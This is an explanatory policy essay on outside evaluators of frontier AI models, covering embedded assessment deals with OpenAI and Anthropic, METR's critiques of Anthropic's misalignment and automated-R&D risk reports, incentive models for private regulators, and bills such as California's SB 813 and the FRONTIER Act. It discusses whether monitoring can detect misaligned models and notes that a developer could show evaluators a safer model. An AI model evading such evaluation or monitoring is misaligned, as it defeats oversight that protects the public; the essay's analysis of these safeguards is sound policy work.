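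Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot with OpenAI. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

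Goodfire's position is the most ambiguous. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like ordinary contracting. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has much more at stake than the fee for a report. Goodfire may still do excellent work for OpenAI's engineers, but an institute should be cautious about using it as an independent evaluator.

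These agreements could help government institutes, because the evaluators will learn how developers train and monitor their models. They could also give an evaluator conflicting duties. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI while advising the EU AI Office on loss of control. If it saw something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, its duty of confidentiality to OpenAI might stop it from telling the AI Office. It is unclear from the public descriptions of the agreements whether it would. An institute that hires such an evaluator should ask that the evaluator's agreement with the developer allow confidential reports to government.

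### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR has already criticised a company it depends on for access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The METR researchers' best guess was that the risk was low in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards worked.

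They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

Jurkovic and colleagues wrote this review under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact it, but Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but says it did not change any conclusions.

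In an earlier critical review in May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report.

The new agreement has so far led to more redaction. In November, METR published its first assessment based on the deeper access, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much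 of the reasoning on trust. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

A single critical review is modest evidence of independence. Suppose an independent evaluator would criticise a report like Anthropic's 80% of the time, and one under the company's influence would do so 30% of the time. Someone who initially thought METR equally likely to be either would, after one critical review, put the chance that it is independent at about 73% (0.8 ÷ 1.1). But an evaluator under the company's influence might criticise such reports fairly often to seem credible. If it did so 60% of the time, the chance would be only about 57% (0.8 ÷ 1.4).

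METR has criticised Anthropic several times. This strengthens the case that it is independent, but less than the same number of unrelated examples would. In all three reviews it also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which may be correct. Its independence would face a harder test if it concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, since that could cost Anthropic a great deal of money. The public record may also be incomplete, because a developer with a veto could have blocked a harsher review by another evaluator without the public knowing.

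The case is also weak evidence about evaluators that developers pay. METR takes no money from Anthropic and has enough donor funding to survive losing access to one company's models. A small firm that earns a fifth of its income from a developer would risk far more by writing the same review.

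## Judging the case for licensed private regulators

A licensed private regulator would be in much the same position as that small firm, because its income would come from the companies it checks. Clark and Hadfield rely on government audits to keep such regulators honest. Institutes that hire contractors have a simpler safeguard: the company being tested neither chooses nor pays the evaluator.

| | Institute working alone | Institute with contractors | Licensed private regulators |
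|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The institute, by hiring staff | The institute, by competition or direct award | The developer, from a list of licence holders |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The developer |
| Who sets the rules? | Government | Government, sometimes using thresholds that contractors propose | Government fixes the outcome, and the private regulator writes the detailed rules |
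| Who decides what a developer must do? | Government, if the law gives it the power | Government, if the law gives it the power | The private regulator, while government decides who keeps a licence |
| Who answers for errors? | Ministers and officials | Ministers and officials, who can drop the contractor | The private regulator, which can lose its licence, and the officials who granted it |

Part of the comparison is hypothetical for Britain and the United States, where the institutes cannot order a developer to do anything.

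The usual case for licensing depends on four claims:

- Government cannot hire enough experts to regulate AI directly.
- Private bodies can.
- Competition improves the private bodies' work.
- Government can still supervise them.

### Can government hire enough experts?

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that government lacks technical expertise, handles information badly and reacts too slowly. People who want government to license or audit AI therefore need to explain why government would do better than the companies themselves.

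The institutes' record gives mixed support to the claim that governments cannot hire experts. UK AISI has hired engineers who can tell a contractor what to build, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The American centre, with its $10 million budget and hiring freeze, fits the critics' description of government much better. But Congress and the administration chose that budget and could choose a different one, so the American case shows only that a government can fail to hire experts, not that governments are unable to.

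The complaint about speed is more convincing. Some American and European purchases took more than four months to arrange, while outside testers sometimes get less than a week with a new model. An institute can avoid most of this delay by signing contracts before it needs them, but then it has to guess which skills it will need.

### Can private bodies?

Private organisations have shown that they can do many parts of a regulator's job, from building cyber ranges to recruiting people for uplift studies, which is good evidence that they can build tests. But none of the institutes' contractors has had to write binding rules for a developer or order it to change a model, so their work provides little evidence about whether private bodies can regulate.

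A private regulator can pay more than a civil service, but it recruits from the same small group of people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which supports a version of the regulatory market, expects at least some of the expertise to come from the AI industry. It suggests possible protections against bias: requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from a regulator's board, and setting a legal cap on the proportion of staff with industry experience.

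These rules would make a shortage of specialists worse. Suppose 60 people in a country can judge whether a model might escape its developer's control, and 45 of them have worked for AI developers. If each private regulator may draw at most half of these specialists from industry, the regulators could employ at most 30 of the 60, made up of the 15 who have never worked for a developer and 15 who have.

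Even Fathom, a nonprofit that supports a regulatory market, estimated that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to act as private certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Fathom campaigns for independent verification of AI and was sponsoring a Californian bill to set up such certifiers. It counted itself among the qualified organisations and hoped to become a certifier, so it had some reason to give a low number. But the estimate is consistent with the overlap among the institutes' suppliers.

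METR, for example, has the staff and money to be a strong private regulator, but it refuses funding from AI companies, and in a regulatory market it would have to fund itself from their fees.

### Does competition improve their work?

The sponsors of a federal bill for licensed verifiers, described below, argued in June 2026 that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a scheme that would exist alongside ordinary law. Private regulators would compete with each other, and the whole market would also compete with the status quo, because developers could compare the two.

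Competition has probably helped the institutes, because a buyer such as DSIT can give quality most of the marks when it scores bids. A developer choosing between two licensed regulators would have no such scoring system, and might well prefer the one that charged less or asked fewer difficult questions.

Competition also divides a small market. Suppose five developers each paid $10 million a year for oversight and four private regulators shared the work equally. Each regulator would receive $12.5 million, only a little more than the American centre's budget, and would need its own biologists, hackers and machine learning engineers. Four teams might invent more than a single team would, but each might be too small to do the job well.

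### A model of how to pay private regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study when competing private regulators would choose to do good work. In their model, each regulator decides whether to be careful or careless. Being careful costs 1 unit more and gives a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless regulator never catches one. Companies see whether their regulator is careful, then decide whether to develop their AI safely.

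The companies are racing for a prize worth 100 per unit of time if the winner works at the safe speed. Safety measures cost 1. A company that skips them works 1.5 times as fast, so its prize is worth 150 per unit of time, but it has a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. A company caught by a regulator has to slow to half the safe speed and then beats a safe rival only a third of the time.

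These figures, from the researchers' main example, give each company the following average payoffs:

| Company's choice | Rival's choice | Careless regulator | Careful regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 19 |

With a careless regulator, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Both companies are therefore unsafe and end up with 30, when each would have had 49 if both had been safe. A careful regulator reverses this. An unsafe company facing a safe rival then has a 40% chance of escaping detection and a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, which is worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 150 = 24. It also has a 60% chance of being caught and then a one-in-three chance of winning anyway, which adds 0.6 × ⅓ × 100 = 20. The total is 44, less than the 49 it would get by being safe.

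Careful regulation works, but regulators need an incentive to be careful. A bounty that government pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company doesn't provide a lasting one. Suppose the bounty is 1.2 and being careful costs the regulator 1. Companies behave safely in front of a careful regulator, so it catches nobody and loses 1, while a careless regulator loses nothing. Over time, regulators learn to be careless and companies go back to being unsafe. A much larger bounty would attract careful regulators while unsafe companies were common, but their income would disappear as soon as they made companies safe.

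Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives, in which government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe conduct. A careful regulator keeps the payment and makes a profit of 0.2, while a careless one ends up with 0 when government finds the unsafe company it missed.

The researchers simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators stopped investing in good tools and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators became careful. Some grew complacent after companies had been safe for a while, and unsafe behaviour then returned.

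The result depends heavily on government finding every failure that a regulator misses. Suppose instead that government finds only a share *d* of them. If the payment is *g*, a careless regulator can expect to keep *g*(1 − *d*), while a careful one makes *g* − 1. Being careful pays only if

*g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *d*), or *g* > 1/*d*

If government finds half of the failures, the payment has to be more than twice the cost of careful work. If it finds a tenth, the payment has to be more than ten times that cost. A government with little expertise of its own would therefore have to pay far more for good private regulation, or accept bad regulation. Bova and colleagues also stress that government needs to monitor AI companies independently, and they describe regulatory markets as a complement to public regulation.

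They also compared the market with a government agency that regulates companies directly. The agency prevented more unsafe conduct, but it slowed companies even where the risks were low enough for society to prefer speed. The market did better overall because its regulators stopped investing when they could not deter anyone.

This comparison doesn't support the expertise-gap premise, because the researchers assumed that the agency was as good at detection as the private regulators. They also assumed that the agency could never relax its rules for low-risk models, although a sensible agency would. They found that overregulation matters much less when a disaster would badly hurt people outside the companies, the situation that most worries the institutes.

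### Can government still supervise them?

Judging private regulators by outcomes could work for money laundering, which is common enough to measure, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator would have a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one would have an 82% chance. Government would need experts to examine the regulators' methods to tell them apart.

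Other industries have tried delegating checks, sometimes with serious failures. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and public authorities to be able to block a release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

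The FAA itself delegates much of its work. It has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and key FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

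An international review concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS software to assess it independently. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 people at Boeing who did the agency's work. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that, among other things, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it.

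A licensed private regulator would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since it would be a separate company with several clients, so the case is a better warning about developers that test their own models. But the FAA's staff also lost track of a product that changed during development. This could easily happen in AI, because developers change their models constantly, including after outsiders have tested them. An AI regulator would also start without the decades of engineering standards that the FAA relied on, and without the very good safety record that had coincided with delegation before the MAX.

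The European system for medical devices is much closer to a regulatory market. Before selling a riskier device, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and notified bodies compete for customers.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its certifier. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never tested the implants or looked at PIP's business records. In 2010, after reports that unusually many implants had ruptured, French government inspectors discovered that PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP's implants.

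PIP's founder went to prison for fraud, and TÜV said PIP had deceived it too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. A French appeal court later found TÜV negligent. Still, TÜV seems to have done roughly what the rules required, and those rules allowed a dishonest manufacturer to prepare for each inspection.

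An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving its private regulator a safer model than the one it sells. The regulator could catch this more easily than TÜV could, because it could use another name to buy access to the public model and compare the two models' answers. A model that the developer uses only internally would be harder to check.

Government can make private checkers stricter, but it may then have fewer of them, as happened after the EU's reforms. A 2017 law required surprise audits and made it harder to qualify as a notified body. By early 2023 fewer than 40 organisations had qualified, compared with about 80 notified bodies a decade earlier. The EU had to postpone its deadlines for manufacturers, partly because there were too few notified bodies.

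### What the institutes' use of contractors implies

The institutes' contracts weaken an important argument for private regulators, which is that government has too few experts. Government got a cyber range from SpecterOps and a chemistry test from SecureBio without giving up any authority. If it can buy the skills it lacks and keep the power to decide, a shortage of experts is not a reason to hand over that power.

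Defenders of the regulatory market can reply that the institutes have tested models but have hardly regulated anyone. Nobody has yet seen a government buy a test, find a dangerous model and force a powerful company to withdraw it on that evidence. The contracts are also weak evidence against Hadfield and Clark's claim that public bodies lack the incentive to invent new ways of regulating.

This reply is fair, but it weakens the case for a regulatory market more than the case for government regulators. No private regulator has forced a developer to withdraw a model either, and the contracts at least show that government can do the technical part of regulation.

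The contracts can also strengthen the case for private regulators. Much of the best expertise is already outside government, and the modest sums that NIST and the EU AI Office pay buy little of it. Developers spend billions, so a law that made them pay for their own oversight could fund far more testing.

But government can make developers pay for evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. American drug companies already pay fees that fund much of the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves their products. Suppose Congress charged the largest AI developers 0.1% of their development spending. A company that spent $10 billion over three years would owe about $3.3 million a year. Five such companies would together pay about $16.7 million a year, more than the American centre's whole budget. The centre could spend the money on contracts with evaluators it chose itself.

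Slow procurement would remain a problem, and a levy would not help an institute that the government wanted to keep small. A legal duty on developers to hire a private regulator might survive such a government better than an institute's budget would. This is probably the best argument for private regulators in the United States, where the centre's position has changed so much in a year. It has little to do with whether government can attract experts.

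A shortage of evaluators is a problem for both arrangements. Institutes already share evaluators with developers and need their own experts to check the evaluators' work. Private regulators would also need expert supervision, probably more of it, because they would make decisions as well as write reports.

The shortage of specialists would probably hurt a regulatory market more than it would hurt a government institute that uses contractors. If METR were Anthropic's private regulator, the government could not use METR to check METR's own work as a regulator. Four competing regulators and a government team to audit them would need five sets of specialists, while an institute with one team of its own and two contractors would need three.

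The supply of evaluators could grow. Steady fees might persuade engineers to leave AI companies and start regulatory firms, as Clark and Hadfield hope, and large consultancies could train people. But the first years would be the hardest, and the first regulators would set precedents for later ones. A government that wanted a regulatory market could reduce this risk by building up its own institute first, since it would need the auditors anyway.

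### California's law

The American bills for private AI regulators have become more cautious as they advanced. The first version of California's SB 813, from 2025, offered developers a strong reward for getting their models certified. A developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over injury or property damage, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct. The state's attorney general would designate the private certifiers but could not alter an applicant's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence.

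The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that people protected from lawsuits have less reason to be careful. Both the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, opposed the bill. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), in October 2025 Fathom was still describing voluntary certification in exchange for some protection from liability, and planned to try again in California and other states.

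CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the bill's successive versions. In one, certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could try to disprove it. Later versions dropped this protection and proposed a state commission to set standards. The legislature then dropped the commission too.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take the steps needed to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The official summary of the bill's final version mentions neither protection from liability nor any power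 for these organisations to give developers orders.

Newsom also signed AB 1405, which requires the agency to open a register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing system before national and international standards were ready, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AI safety groups had supported an earlier version of SB 813, and several technology trade associations had opposed it.

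Other states have moved in the same direction:

- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme, which Fathom had supported.
- Virginia ordered a study of whether to license verification organisations and whether any state agency could manage the licensing (Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*).
- A bill put before the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence for them.
- Illinois enacted SB 315, whose main distinguishing feature is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP.

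### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who published a draft in June 2026 and introduced a revised version in July. The draft would have had the American centre license the verifiers. The revised bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would also require any developer of frontier models to hire a verifier if, over three years, the developer had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

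The verifier would judge whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and gives it a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The model passes because the expected damage is $10 billion. If the verifier puts the chance at 6%, the expected damage is $60 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 6% chance, so the verifier would have a great deal of discretion.

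A verifier would have to report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The process after each report is quick:

1. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about any recommendations.
2. Within another 7 days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes the report with permitted redactions.

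The verifier would be much weaker than the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark imagined. It could recommend changes and refer violations to the authorities, but it could not fine anyone. The bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or file their reports. They do not expressly cover a developer that files every report but declines to follow the verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary could write rules that require corrective action.

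Public enforcement would therefore remain, but it would be strongest in emergencies. If a verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. An emergency order would last 45 days at first, and violating one could cost $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The government would have fewer tools for a risk that was serious but not imminent. Fathom, which strongly supports the bill, wants it to let the government push companies to fix such problems earlier.

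The rules for losing a licence resemble Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A verifier could therefore lose its business by missing real faults, and it would gain nothing from inventing them. But this works only if the Under Secretary's staff can discover what verifiers miss. The bill lets the staff demand extra assessments and see all the evidence, which would help if they had the expertise to use it.

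The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is arguably reasonable, since no small company could pay for a disaster costing billions, and few would apply for a licence if they might have to. But this protection is so broad that even a grossly negligent verifier might have little to lose except its licence. Under such a rule, PIP's victims probably could not have won damages for TÜV's negligence.

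The bill's official summary describes no similar protection for developers. But the bill would benefit them by stopping states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It targets existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

| | Must developers take part? | Who is protected from lawsuits? | What happens to public enforcement? |
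|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 as proposed in early 2025 | No | Developers of certified models | Certificates would have defeated many injury claims in court |
| SB 813 as enacted | No | Nobody, according to the official summary | No change |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, the very largest | Verifiers | Federal fines and emergency orders, but less room for state rules |

The FRONTIER Act has supporters in both parties. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, praised the bill for setting uniform standards and said researchers and civil society groups had helped improve the draft, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation called it the most promising proposal so far, mainly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that some people in industry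 thought the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules went too far.

The bill seems to reflect doubts about the supply of verifiers. It would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client. If no others had qualified by then, that verifier would have a monopoly in a market meant to be competitive.

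In September 2026 the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
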